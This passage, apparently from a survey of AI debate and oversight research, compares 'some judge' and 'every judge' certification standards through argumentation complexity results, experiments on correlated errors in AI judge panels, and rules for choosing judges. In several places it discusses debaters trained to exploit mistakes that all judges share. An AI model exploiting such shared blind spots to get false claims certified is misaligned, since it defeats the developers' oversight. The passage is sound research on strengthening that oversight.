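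Both questions also take polynomial time when at most two arguments share each value, provided the arguments form two groups with no attacks inside either group. The software example meets these conditions after Alice adds the argument that the update passed its reliability tests. To find out whether every judge accepts her argument for release, the developer only has to check its attackers. Every judge accepts it exactly when each attacker has a different value from it and no judge would accept that attacker once all arguments with the release argument's value were removed. The only attacker is Bob's argument about the service breaking. Removing Alice's security argument leaves the test result in place, which defeats Bob's argument under every ranking. All six judges therefore accept the release, and the developer does not have to go through their rankings.

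If Bob replies that the tests did not cover peak traffic, three arguments concern reliability. With three arguments per value, either standard is hard to check in general, even if the attacks form a tree. With two per value, checking is also hard if the arguments do not form two separate groups. Kim and colleagues show that checking either standard takes only linear time if the whole network, including links between arguments with the same value as well as attacks, is close to a tree. In each of these results, the two standards are either both easy or both hard to check.

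When at most two arguments share a value, a credulous certificate can take the form of a short debate. In the city project, the second sustainability argument attacks the first. An economic argument defeats the second sustainability argument if economics ranks above sustainability. Another economic argument attacks that economic argument, but a traffic argument defeats the attacker if traffic ranks above economics. Nothing attacks the traffic argument. These five arguments prove that a judge who ranks traffic first, economics second and sustainability third accepts the first sustainability argument. Kim and colleagues call this a certifying path.

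### Where "every" is harder

The two questions differ more in difficulty under the older definitions of credulous and sceptical acceptance, which range over preferred extensions. According to Dunne and Bench-Capon, credulous acceptance is NP-complete, while sceptical acceptance is Π₂ᵖ-complete.

The difference arises because a preferred extension cannot be contained in a larger defensible set. Naming any defensible set that contains the argument proves credulous acceptance, because every such set is part of some preferred extension. Refuting sceptical acceptance requires naming a preferred extension that omits the argument and proving that no larger defensible set contains that extension. Checking this is itself coNP-complete, so the refutation is no longer short.

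Other kinds of extension give different results. A stable extension has no attacks between its members and attacks every argument outside it. Checking whether a set is stable is easy, and credulous acceptance is NP-complete while sceptical acceptance is coNP-complete. A complete extension is a defensible set that contains every argument it defends. For complete extensions, credulous acceptance is NP-complete, but sceptical acceptance takes only polynomial time because the arguments that belong to every complete extension form the smallest one. A computer can build it by accepting the arguments that nobody attacks, rejecting whatever those arguments attack, and repeating this with the arguments that remain.

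Baumeister, Neugebauer and Rothe, in *Credulous and Skeptical Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, add a second layer of uncertainty. In an incomplete framework, it is uncertain whether some arguments or attacks exist. Each way of settling these doubts produces an ordinary framework, called a completion. An argument may be credulously or sceptically accepted in at least one completion ("possible") or in all of them ("necessary"). The difficulty of checking each of these four cases depends on the kind of extension. The last column uses the grounded extension, which is the smallest complete extension.

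| Question | Preferred | Stable | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| possible credulous: some extension of some completion | NP | NP | NP |
| necessary credulous: some extension of every completion | Π₂ᵖ | Π₂ᵖ | coNP |
| possible sceptical: every extension of some completion | Σ₃ᵖ | Σ₂ᵖ | NP |
| necessary sceptical: every extension of every completion | Π₂ᵖ | coNP | coNP |

Each question is complete for the class shown, and Σ₃ᵖ belongs to the third level of the hierarchy, where questions have three layers. Two layers of the same kind merge into one. For example, a proof of possible credulous acceptance can name a completion and a defensible set together. The mixed questions are harder because layers of different kinds usually do not merge.

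A completion in Baumeister and colleagues' work could represent a judge with a particular view of which objections are relevant, although they do not discuss judges in a debate. "Possible" then corresponds to credulous certification and "necessary" to sceptical certification. The two standards are equally hard to check if each judge uses the grounded extension. The sceptical standard is harder if each judge accepts whatever appears in some preferred extension, but the credulous standard is harder if each judge accepts only what appears in all preferred extensions (Σ₃ᵖ, compared with Π₂ᵖ for the sceptical standard).

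Questions in these classes can still be answered in practice. *Deciding Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* describes algorithms for both NP-hard and coNP-hard versions that use SAT solvers, programs that solve logic puzzles like the one with the switches. Baumeister, Järvisalo and colleagues (2021) tested this approach in *Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* and found it viable. A solver can find a dissenting judge by solving the puzzle, or establish that no judge dissents by proving that the puzzle has no solution.

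### Naming the judge as a move in the debate

In an idealised debate, the debaters can do the searching. Suppose each judge has a short description, and a computer can check that it belongs to J and work out the judge's verdict from it. The choice of judge can then be the first move:

- credulous: ∃ j ∈ J ∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ … H(j, q, x₁, y₁, x₂, …);
- sceptical: ∀ j ∈ J ∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ … H(j, q, x₁, y₁, x₂, …).

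Alice names the judge under the credulous standard, and Bob does under the sceptical standard. Alice hears Bob's choice before she argues, so this follows the judge-by-judge reading. If the debate has polynomially many moves, checking either standard stays within PSPACE, because a computer with a polynomial amount of memory could go through the judges one at a time and reuse the same memory for each.

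The extra move can matter in a very short debate. If Alice makes a single statement and Bob makes none, the credulous question is in NP because Alice can name a judge and make her statement in one move. The sceptical question is in Π₂ᵖ because she needs a statement for every judge Bob might name.

Human judges can't be described briefly, but the same method can work with a list of their names. Chen and colleagues note that the theorem linking debate with PSPACE still holds when the computation consults a black box, such as human judgment. The box could take a person's name and a question and return that person's answer. The corresponding theorem for a single AI system without an opponent does not always hold when the computation consults a black box.

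This could save a lot of human time. With a panel of 100, Bob names the person most likely to reject Alice's claim, and only that person has to judge the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how much of a debate's transcript a judge has to read. Alice writes out a computation step by step, Bob points to an alleged error, and the judge checks only that place. For an input of n bits, the judge needs to read a number of bits proportional to log n. Naming the judge adds little to this, since a ranking of ten values takes 22 bits and one of the 5,051 sets of answers in the earlier example takes 13.

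All this assumes that the debaters can find the right judge. A dispute built from a hard switch puzzle may have one dissenting judge among millions, and a real Bob may never find that judge. Under the sceptical standard, Alice then gets a certificate she should not have, which is a failure of soundness. A hard search threatens only completeness under the credulous standard, because Alice's claim goes uncertified if she cannot find the one judge who supports it.

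Checking is much easier if the developer already knows that the judges agree. Suppose an AI system lists 10,000 human answers and the conclusion that follows from them, and the developer knows that changing up to 2% of the true answers would not affect the conclusion. If the system's conclusion is wrong, more than 200 of its listed answers must be wrong too, and about 150 random checks have a 95% chance of finding one. Chen and colleagues develop this idea into protocols that need no opponent and let the checker read only part of the list. These protocols assume that the conclusion is robust to such changes and don't test it, so the developer still needs another way to establish that the judges agree. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol works for every computation. If a conclusion depends on every answer, the checker may have to verify them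 all.

A developer who tries to avoid both standards by designing a single rule that always picks the right side also faces a hard problem. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, describe this problem by listing the possible situations, which side should win in each, and what each debater can say. Evaluating a given rule takes time polynomial in the size of this description, but deciding whether some rule always picks the right winner is NP-complete. Even polynomial time can be long, because the description can be very large. In their example, two economists each choose four of 200 historical cases to support their side, so a rule written as a table would need about 65 million rows and as many columns.

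### A frozen copy of Bob

Irving's rule, which lets Bob overrule a small share of the human answers, involves judges with no short description. Even if questions were only 100 bits long, Bob's classifier would have to cover about 10³⁰ of them. Irving notes that a table covering every question exceeds polynomial space, so Bob cannot write it out as a move in a debate.

Cliff, the saved copy of Bob, replaces the table. Irving borrows the idea from cross-examination, in which debaters can question an earlier copy of their opponent. Because Cliff returns to the saved state after each reply, he cannot remember earlier questions and adjust his answers to fit them. His flags therefore behave like a fixed table, although nobody writes it out.

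It is usually easy to check that Cliff stays within the limit on flags. If the limit is 1% and Cliff flags 5% of questions, a random sample of 1,000 questions will contain about 50 flags, compared with about 10 at the limit. Only Cliff has to answer these questions, so the check takes no human judging time. A limit of 0.01% would need a much larger sample, since at that rate even 10,000 questions would contain only about one flag.

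Irving concedes that Cliff has to work out a lot in advance. Suppose Alice divides each claim into ten subclaims and does this for five levels, producing 100,000 leaf questions. An ordinary Bob looks at ten subclaims on each level and follows one of them, so he examines only 50. Cliff has to be ready for any of the 100,000, because the developer saves him before anyone knows where the debate will go. Bob could then have to do most of the work that debate is meant to save him.

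Irving suggests building Cliff gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but he does not know how to do it. The obvious plan, giving each branch a share of the permitted flags, could produce inconsistent flags because the same question to H, such as whether the tests covered peak traffic, may come up in several branches. If one branch's Cliff flagged the question and another's did not, their flags would not form a single classifier. It would also be unclear which branch's share the flag should count against.

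### Worst answers, one leaf at a time

For some sets of judges, the developer can check a verdict without searching through them. Suppose the judges may disagree about m leaf questions, J contains every combination of the plausible answers, and making an answer more favourable to Alice never makes the verdict worse for her. The developer can then give every disputed question its least favourable plausible answer and work out the verdict once. If Alice wins, she wins before every judge, since no judge's answers are worse for her. If she loses, the judge who gives those answers is in J and rejects her claim. For the credulous standard, the developer uses the most favourable answers instead. With 20 disputed yes-or-no questions, either check takes one calculation instead of more than a million.

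A similar shortcut can make "every" easier to check than "some". Mailly (2020), in *A Note on Rich Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, asks whether a given set of arguments is an extension of an incomplete framework. For most kinds of extension, checking whether this holds in every completion takes polynomial time, while checking whether it holds in some completion is NP-complete. A later definition of the problem makes both checks easy. The method for "every" builds one suitable completion. If only attacks are uncertain and the question is whether the set is stable, the worst completion includes every uncertain attack between members of the set and omits every uncertain attack by a member on an outsider. A set that is stable there is stable in every completion.

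The shortcut fails if one answer can help both sides. "The update rewrites the login system" may support both Alice's claim that the update closes the security hole and Bob's claim that it may break the service. The developer then can't tell in advance whether "yes" or "no" is worse for Alice, and may have to try both. The number of combinations again grows exponentially with the number of such questions.

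The worst-answer shortcut also fails when the answers depend on one another. In a ranking, for example, a judge who puts security above reliability and reliability above speed must also put security above speed. A limit on the number of errors also makes answers dependent. Suppose Alice has three arguments, which need a "yes" to questions 1 and 2, to 2 and 3, and to 3 and 4. People answer "yes" to all four questions, and each admissible judge may change at most one answer. Every judge then accepts at least one argument, so the sceptical standard certifies her claim. The shortcut would change all four answers to "no" and wrongly refuse to certify it.

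With a limit of two changes, Bob can spoil all three arguments by changing the answers to questions 2 and 3. Finding a few questions that spoil every argument in a long list is a standard NP-complete problem called hitting set. Credulous certification is much easier here, because the developer only has to find one argument that needs few enough changes to succeed. The difficulty would reverse if the list contained Bob's objections instead and Alice won whenever all of them failed. One objection that could succeed within the limit would then be enough to refute sceptical certification, while credulous certification would require finding a few changes that spoiled every objection.

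The same issue arises in robust Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process models a series of choices in which each action leads to the next situation with a certain probability. In the robust version, these probabilities are uncertain and the planner prepares for the worst case. If the uncertainty is "rectangular", meaning that the probabilities in one situation can vary independently of those in another, the planner can work backwards and find the worst case for each situation separately. Without this independence, even evaluating a fixed plan can be NP-hard. Planners therefore sometimes treat the uncertainty as rectangular when it is not. For example, if at most one of two roads can be blocked, such a planner prepares for both being blocked.

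A developer can make the same trade-off with judges by expanding J to include every combination of their answers. If the worst combination upholds Alice's claim, every real judge does too, so the sceptical standard remains safe and becomes easy to check, although fewer true claims will be certified. The same expansion makes the credulous standard unsafe, because a combination that mixes different judges' answers may uphold a claim that no real judge upholds.

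## How far judges of the same case agree, and how often they err together

The sceptical standard stops a false claim only if at least one judge rejects it, so it matters how often all the judges make the same mistake. The earlier five-judge calculation used invented error rates, but several experiments have measured real ones. Most of them use AI models as judges and have no trained debaters. They show how often judges err together on ordinary material, and a debater trying to fool the judges could make shared errors more common.

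### Three verifiers of exam answers

The nearest thing to a comparison of the two standards comes from checking exam answers. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, had an AI system answer 185 expert-level questions and used three verifiers to decide which answers to trust. One verifier, also called Theoria, rewrites a solution as a series of small steps, and AI judges check whether a citation, a calculation or the question itself justifies each step. The other two, Claude Opus and a GPT-5.5 model, rate their confidence in each answer as a whole. Theoria certified 105 answers, so Saldivar and Slivinski also counted the 105 highest-rated answers from each of the other verifiers as certified.

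They then combined the verifiers. Requiring all three to accept an answer corresponds to the sceptical standard, and requiring at least one to accept it corresponds to the credulous standard. In the table, precision is the share of certified answers that match the answer key, and coverage is the share of all 185 answers that the rule certifies.

| Certified by | Right | Wrong | Precision | Coverage |
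|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three verifiers | 65 | 2 | 97.0% | 36.2% |
| at least two | 102 | 7 | 93.6% | 58.9% |
| at least one | 125 | 15 | 89.3% | 75.7% |

Moving from the sceptical standard (all three judges) to the credulous one (at least one judge) adds 60 right answers and 13 wrong ones. On these figures, the sceptical standard is better if certifying a wrong answer does more than about 4.6 times as much harm as certifying a right one does good; otherwise the credulous standard is better.

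Certified answers were least reliable when only one of the three verifiers had certified them. Of these 31 answers, 23 (74%) were right, compared with 84% of all the AI system's answers. A developer who knew only that one verifier had approved an answer and two had not should therefore have trusted it less than the system's average answer.

The two answers that passed all three verifiers but were marked wrong may both be right. Saldivar and Slivinski asked four AI judges to review the cases in which Theoria disagreed with the answer key, and the judges reached no consistent verdict on either answer. With only 67 unanimous certificates, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 90% to 99%. The verifiers are also not debate judges, since nobody argued against the answers or trained the system to win the verifiers' approval.

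A second experiment suggests that judges can err separately even if they use the same model. Saldivar and Slivinski planted one error in each of 95 proofs and had GPT-5.5 check them in two ways. It caught 90 errors when it checked each step and 79 when it judged the proof as a whole. A developer who required a proof to pass both checks would have accepted four bad proofs, compared with 17 for a developer who required it to pass only one. Most of the difference came from hidden premises, which are easier to notice when each step's assumptions must be written out.

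### When every judge is wrong

Similar judges on larger panels often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the most common answer among 100 people as the correct one.

All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong about 29 of them, or 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, that share would have been about 0.02%. On another 22 pairs, the models gave different answers, all of them wrong. So no judge on the panel was right about 51 pairs, or 5.1% of all pairs, and the main argument for the sceptical standard did not apply to them.

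On the same figures, the credulous standard would certify the correct answer for 949 of the 1,000 pairs, because at least one model gave it. But for 659 of those pairs, it would also certify a wrong answer that another model gave. The sceptical standard would certify 290 correct answers and 29 wrong ones, and leave 681 pairs undecided. It therefore seems better for a developer who has to act on a verdict, although one wrong answer in every eleven certified may still be too many. Some of the 29 wrong answers may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences on which people disagreed.

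Kohli summarises the overlap with a formula from survey statistics. If a panel has n judges and the average correlation between two judges' errors is r, the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. The correlation is 0 if the judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same cases. Kohli measured an r of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 judges. Even an unlimited number of models with this correlation would be worth only 1/r, or about 2.6. The formula describes how much a panel reduces random variation in an average, and it does not give the chance that every judge is wrong. It is still useful for comparing panels. Kohli estimates that similar panels of people would be worth between four and six judges, on the assumption that the people are interchangeable.

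Choosing models from different developers may not help much. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each of the seven developers, the panel's value fell to 1.9 judges. The two models whose errors overlapped most, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, come from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find substantially more overlap between models from the same developer, but also more overlap between models that were individually accurate.

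Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs with a known answer. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the same formula, the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

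Hossain and colleagues added five smaller open models to a panel of six leading models, including three versions of Gemini. This raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because the smaller models shared few errors with the leading ones. But the smaller models were right only about two thirds of the time. Under the sceptical standard, each would block about a third of the correct verdicts, so adding them would greatly reduce coverage.

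Using a different type of AI judge may not prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised models that score work against a list of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised model. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small language models was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, because the strongest judges shared most of their errors.

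Adding judges can make a unanimous verdict less reliable. In the earlier example of partly shared mistakes, each judge accepts 10% of false claims, including the 5% that every judge accepts. Suppose each judge also independently rejects 10% of true claims, and a developer tests 1,000 true claims and 1,000 false ones.

| Judges | True claims all uphold | False claims all uphold | Share of certificates that are wrong |
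|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 810 | 53 | 6% |
| 5 | 590 | 50 | 8% |
| 10 | 349 | 50 | 13% |

After the second judge, requiring each extra judge to agree removes many true claims but almost no false ones, because every judge accepts the false claims that remain. Unanimity is therefore strong evidence only if the judges' errors on false claims are independent.

### What discussion does to disagreement

A developer might try to resolve disagreements by letting the judges confer. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) tested this by having seven models from seven providers judge whether 600 programs were correct. A full set of tests determined the right answer for each program. The models first voted separately. In each of three further rounds, every model saw the other six verdicts with short extracts of the reasoning behind them, then voted again. Shu calls these exchanges debate, but they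 take place between the judges, with no Alice or Bob.

All seven models gave usable verdicts in every round for 291 programs. They were unanimous on 39.5% of these before discussion, 95.2% after one round and 99.3% after three. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%, while the number of unanimous wrong verdicts rose from 8 to 22. By the end, every wrong majority verdict was unanimous. Shu also ran a smaller test on maths problems with one round of discussion.

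| Task | When the judges voted | Unanimous verdicts | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (291 programs) | before discussion | 115 | 8 (7.0%) |
| Code (291 programs) | after three rounds | 289 | 22 (7.6%) |
| Maths (141 answers) | before discussion | 104 | 1 (1.0%) |
| Maths (141 answers) | after one round | 137 | 7 (5.1%) |

In maths, agreement after discussion was clearly weaker evidence than agreement before it, though the numbers are small. On the code task, the error rate among unanimous verdicts hardly changed. But the judges agreed on almost everything after discussion, so their agreement no longer helped separate reliable verdicts from unreliable ones.

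The code result probably understates what was lost, because many of the most disputed programs are missing from it. Shu left out 309 programs because at least one model, usually the same one, gave an unusable reply. Before the discussion, the judges had split four to three on 28.5% of these programs, compared with 3.4% of those that remained. Disagreement was a useful warning before the judges talked. In the separate votes on all 600 programs, the majority was right 65.3% of the time when the split was four to three and 85.5% otherwise.

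Discussion also removed nearly all the practical difference between the two standards, which disagree only when the judges are split. The judges were split on 176 of the 291 programs before discussion and on only two after three rounds. This raised the sceptical standard's coverage from under 40% to over 99%, but the panel's accuracy barely improved.

Persuasion explains little of the increase in agreement. Shu produced about 80% of it by asking the models to take a second careful look without seeing any other verdicts, and about 92% by showing them the other verdicts without the reasoning. When Shu showed them invented verdicts chosen at random, about nine in ten of the models that changed their verdicts moved towards the invented majority. A developer who wants independent evidence should therefore record each judge's first verdict before asking for a second look or revealing the other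 verdicts.

Disagreement among judges is also useful to a developer who has an outside check. Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests. This could correct the majority's verdict on two programs before the discussion, but it changed no verdicts afterwards because the majorities were too large for one vote to overturn. Under the sceptical standard, a developer could instead add the tests to the panel as an extra judge, and a failed test would block the claim "this program is correct" even if all seven models upheld it.

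Carro and colleagues found that forcing judges to agree can make them less accurate. They gave three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different beliefs about a topic, some correct and some false, and had them discuss a debate they had read. When the copies had to reach a consensus, the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels where most copies started with the correct belief, it fell from 93% to 82%. Copies in the minority changed their answers far more often than those in the majority, and those that were right switched more often than those that were wrong. If a developer makes the judges talk until they agree, a unanimous verdict may therefore reflect pressure to conform and should not count as sceptical certification.

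Discussion helped more in panels of seven judges that mixed several models and personas, where it raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Among people who had read a debate, discussing it barely changed accuracy, which stayed at about 62%. A developer can still use discussion to look for mistakes, as long as they keep the judges' separate verdicts on record and base the certificate on those.

### One model in three roles

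The separate votes are worth less if all the judges are the same model. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, built a panel from three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat and asked it whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. One copy acted as a sceptic who looked for gaps, one as an advocate for it, and one as an expert who checked that the evidence covered every part of the claim. They judged separately, read one another's arguments and then judged again.

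The advocate and the expert made largely the same mistakes, with correlations between their errors of 0.67 to 0.93 across six datasets. The sceptic was more independent on some tasks, where the correlation between its errors and the advocate's was as low as 0.29, but on another dataset the correlation was 0.98. Instructing a copy to be critical may therefore add a real check in one field and almost none in another, so the developer has to measure the effect for each kind of question.

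The discussion added few new arguments. Ji measured how far each second-round argument differed in meaning from the first-round arguments, and the typical score was 0.07, where 0 means no difference. Ji concludes that the second round mostly changed how readily the copies accepted a claim and seldom brought in new evidence. That change helped on datasets where the panel had been too strict or too lenient, and hurt on others.

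Rewriting the prompts helped only a little. Ji tried seven alternatives to the originals on 120 questions, and the panel got 49 of the questions wrong with every version. In 40 of these cases, the evidence supported the claim but the panel said it did not. Even if each version of the panel counted as a separate judge, the credulous standard would not have certified these claims, because no version upheld them. The other versions answered no question correctly that the best one got wrong.

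These results favour neither standard. They show that a panel of copies of one model can look like several judges while giving a developer little of the protection that several judges would provide. An important gap in Ji's experiment is that it compared three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat with a single GPT-5 mini judge, so it cannot show whether three copies did better than one.

### Judges with different beliefs

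People who disagree about a subject might make different mistakes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports a study of 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who doubted the scientific consensus. Debate raised the mainstream group's accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1% and the sceptical group's from 62.0% to 69.0%. When a single AI adviser argued for one side instead, the mainstream group's accuracy fell to about 56%, while the sceptical group's rose to 64.3%.

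Both groups did about equally well after debate, so their accuracy gives no reason to exclude either from J. But certification depends on how often a mainstream judge and a sceptical judge are wrong about the same claim, which the study does not report. Suppose a developer asks one judge from each group. If their errors are independent, they agree 58% of the time, and about 85% of the verdicts they agree on are right. If their errors overlap as much as possible, they agree 98% of the time, but only about 70% of those verdicts are right. The sceptical standard would improve on a single judge in the first case, but hardly at all in the second.

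The study compared human judges with a model judge, GPT-4o, on the same claims. After debate, they agreed on 67.9% of verdicts. Each was right about 70% of the time, so they would have agreed on only about 58% of verdicts if their errors had been independent. On these figures, the person and the model shared some of their mistakes, and about 79% of the verdicts they agreed on were right. Adding a model to a human panel would therefore provide some protection against wrong verdicts, but less than if their errors were independent.

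Debate can also push judges further apart. In one experiment, Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a correct or a false general belief about the topic, then had it judge debates. After debate, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the correct belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Overall, the change in accuracy was not statistically significant. The effect varied between models. With a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%.

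If both versions of Claude Sonnet 4 belonged to J, neither standard would be much use. They disagreed about at least 85% of the debates, so the credulous standard would usually certify both sides and the sceptical standard would usually certify neither. The two judges rarely err on the same debate, but one errs so often that they seldom agree. Agreement between judges who err on different debates is stronger evidence only if each judge is also reasonably accurate.

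No study appears to compare the two standards by training debaters against each of them. Carro and colleagues point out that their debaters argued for assigned statements, so the results describe typical debates and not the worst a debater could do. To test the standards directly, researchers could train one pair of debaters on a reward that requires approval from at least one judge and another pair on a reward that requires approval from all of them, using the same judges and questions with known answers. They could then count the false claims each standard certified and the true ones it refused, and check whether training had taught the debaters to exploit mistakes that all the judges share.

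## Which judges count as admissible, and standards between some and all

Both standards depend on J, the set of judges that nobody can rule out. Somebody has to decide which judges belong in J, and that decision can matter as much as the choice of standard. A developer can also choose a standard between "some judge" and "every judge", for example by counting or weighting the judges who uphold the verdict.

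### What one more judge can do

Enlarging J makes the credulous standard easier to meet and the sceptical standard harder to meet. The decision theorist Brian Hill (2022) notes the same effect in sets of probability distributions, where fewer judgements hold under every distribution when the set is larger.

Admitting a single bad judge can get a false claim certified under the credulous standard and block a true one under the sceptical standard. Leaving out the right judge can block a true claim under the credulous standard and get a false one certified under the sceptical standard.

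| Mistake in drawing J | Risk under the credulous standard | Risk under the sceptical standard |
|---|---|---|
| a wrong judge gets in | certifying a false claim | refusing a true claim |
| the right judge stays out | refusing a true claim | certifying a false claim |

A developer who mainly fears false certificates should therefore include doubtful judges under the sceptical standard and exclude them under the credulous one. It should also settle J before seeing any verdicts. Otherwise, a company that wants to release its update could wait to see which judges object and then find a reason to call them inadmissible.

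### Rankings, panels and near neighbours

When judges differ only in their values, J can contain every ranking of those values. A developer can shorten this list by defending a single priority between two values. Four values allow 24 rankings, but only 12 if everyone accepts that safety comes before speed. The method assumes that the judges agree on what the arguments are and which value each one promotes. Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019) make the same assumption in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, and they call it restrictive because people in many disputes also disagree about those things. Including every ranking does not protect against a factual mistake that all the judges share.

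A panel of people or AI models can include judges who disagree about facts. It is also much smaller than the set of all possible judges, so it may leave out the right one. Reducing J to the single best expert requires knowing who that is, and on some questions a developer has no reliable way to tell.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research into whether the next AI system is safe. Some of this work is "crisp", such as proving a theorem, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Other tasks are "fuzzy", with no clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree. For example, researchers may run an experiment on a model they deliberately trained to misbehave, and someone then has to judge how much the result shows about a different, more capable system.

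Debate may isolate that question, but a person still has to answer it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current oversight protocols assume one person can give a clear and correct judgement on each subtask. Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to keep disagreeing about some subtasks, although dividing up the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

In many fields, later results show which experts were wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. In AI safety, releasing a dangerous system to find out who was right could be catastrophic, so a developer often can't use outcomes to remove mistaken experts from J. The ether example also shows that a large panel of experts can include no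 one who is right.

Experts may agree about every piece of evidence and still disagree about the conclusion. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, all ten mislead about once in ten million cases. If all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory has a 20% chance of being false, they all mislead one time in five. J therefore needs judges who disagree about how the papers depend on one another, as well as about what each paper shows.

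A developer can also start from one real person and admit every judge who differs from that person on at most a fraction ε of questions. The developer has to choose ε and decide whether to measure errors on the questions people normally receive or on those trained debaters ask, which are Irving's two ways of measuring them.

The choice can greatly change who belongs to J. Suppose there are a million ordinary questions, all equally likely, and the person always gets 5,000 strange ones among them wrong and the rest right. Trained debaters steer towards the strange questions, which make up 60% of what they ask. With an ε of 1%, the results are as follows.

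| Questions used to measure errors | Person's error rate | Is the right judge in J? | Other judges in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary questions | 0.5% | yes | some who give any answers at all to the strange questions |
| questions from debates | 60% | no | only those who repeat nearly all of the person's mistakes |

If the developer uses ordinary questions, the sceptical standard keeps out false claims but cannot certify any claim that depends only on strange questions. Using questions from debates instead lets more claims pass, but every judge in J may then uphold the same false one.

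The limit on errors remains an assumption in both cases. The developer can observe the debaters' questions, but a change in J changes which arguments win, and further training may then lead the debaters to ask different questions. A developer who relies on an error rate from debates therefore has to measure it again after training.

### A judge that no preferences produce

A developer who builds J by combining separate uncertainties can accidentally include impossible judges. Yuste-Ginel (2026) gives an example in *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks*. Argument X concludes r and argument Y concludes not-r, so they attack each other. An attack fails only if the judge strictly prefers the attacked argument to its attacker.

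Nobody knows whether the judge considers X at least as good as Y, or whether the judge considers Y at least as good as X, so there are four possibilities.

| The judge accepts | Does X defeat Y? | Does Y defeat X? |
|---|---|---|
| neither comparison | yes | yes |
| only "X is at least as good as Y" | yes | no |
| only "Y is at least as good as X" | no | yes |
| both comparisons | yes | yes |

The top and bottom rows have the same result, so the four possibilities produce only three patterns of defeat. Each pattern contains at least one defeat, because both attacks could fail only if the judge strictly preferred X to Y and also Y to X.

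Suppose the developer ignores preferences and records only that each of the two defeats may or may not happen, independently of the other. This gives four patterns, including one with no defeats. If each pattern represents a judge, the extra judge, for whom neither defeat happens, accepts both X and Y.

Let X be a test report that concludes the update fixes a bug, and Y one that concludes it doesn't. No judge with real preferences accepts both. But if J includes the impossible judge, the credulous standard certifies that both are acceptable, and the sceptical standard can no longer certify that a judge must reject at least one of them.

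Requiring at least one of the two defeats to happen fixes the problem in this example. Yuste-Ginel shows that other cases need another kind of rule, under which an argument that defeats a premise must also defeat any larger argument that relies on that premise. Without this rule, J could contain a judge who rejects "the tests covered peak traffic" but still accepts a safety argument based on it. Neither kind of rule alone is enough for every case. Yuste-Ginel conjectures that the two together are, but has not proved it.

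### Counting judges

The simplest compromise between "some" and "every" is a quota, which certifies a claim if at least k of the n judges uphold it. The credulous standard is a quota of 1, and the sceptical standard is a quota of n. Suppose five judges each accept 10% of false claims and reject 10% of true ones. The table compares independent errors with the earlier example of partly shared errors, in which all five judges accept the same 5% of false claims.

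| Judges who must uphold the claim | False claims certified, independent errors | False claims certified, partly shared errors | True claims certified, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 28% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 7.4% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 5.1% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 5.0% | 91.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 59.0% |

A quota of three judges avoids most of the mistakes that come from requiring only one judge, or every judge, to uphold a verdict. When the judges share errors, raising the quota from three to five barely reduces the number of false certificates but loses about 40% of the true ones.

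A quota gives a weaker guarantee than the sceptical standard. Under the sceptical standard, one judge's rejection is enough to keep out a false claim, whereas a quota of k out of n judges keeps it out only if at least n − k + 1 reject it. With a quota of three out of five, a judge who rejects a false claim can't block it unless at least two others reject it too.

Suppose each of n judges upholds either p or not-p. Then p meets a quota of k judges exactly when not-p falls short of a quota of n − k + 1. A quota above half therefore never certifies both a claim and its denial, but a quota of half or less can.

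Using a quota also requires deciding what counts as a separate judge. If two of five judges uphold a claim, it lacks a majority. Adding two exact copies of a judge who upholds it gives it a majority of four out of seven. The copies don't change the result under the credulous or sceptical standard, because they add no new opinion. A quota is therefore easier to manipulate when J contains AI models, which anyone can copy.

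### Weighing judges

Weights can solve the problem of copies. Let w(j) be the probability that j is the right judge, with all the weights adding up to 1. The developer certifies p if the judges who uphold it have a total weight of at least t. Ten copies of a model can then share the weight that a single copy would have.

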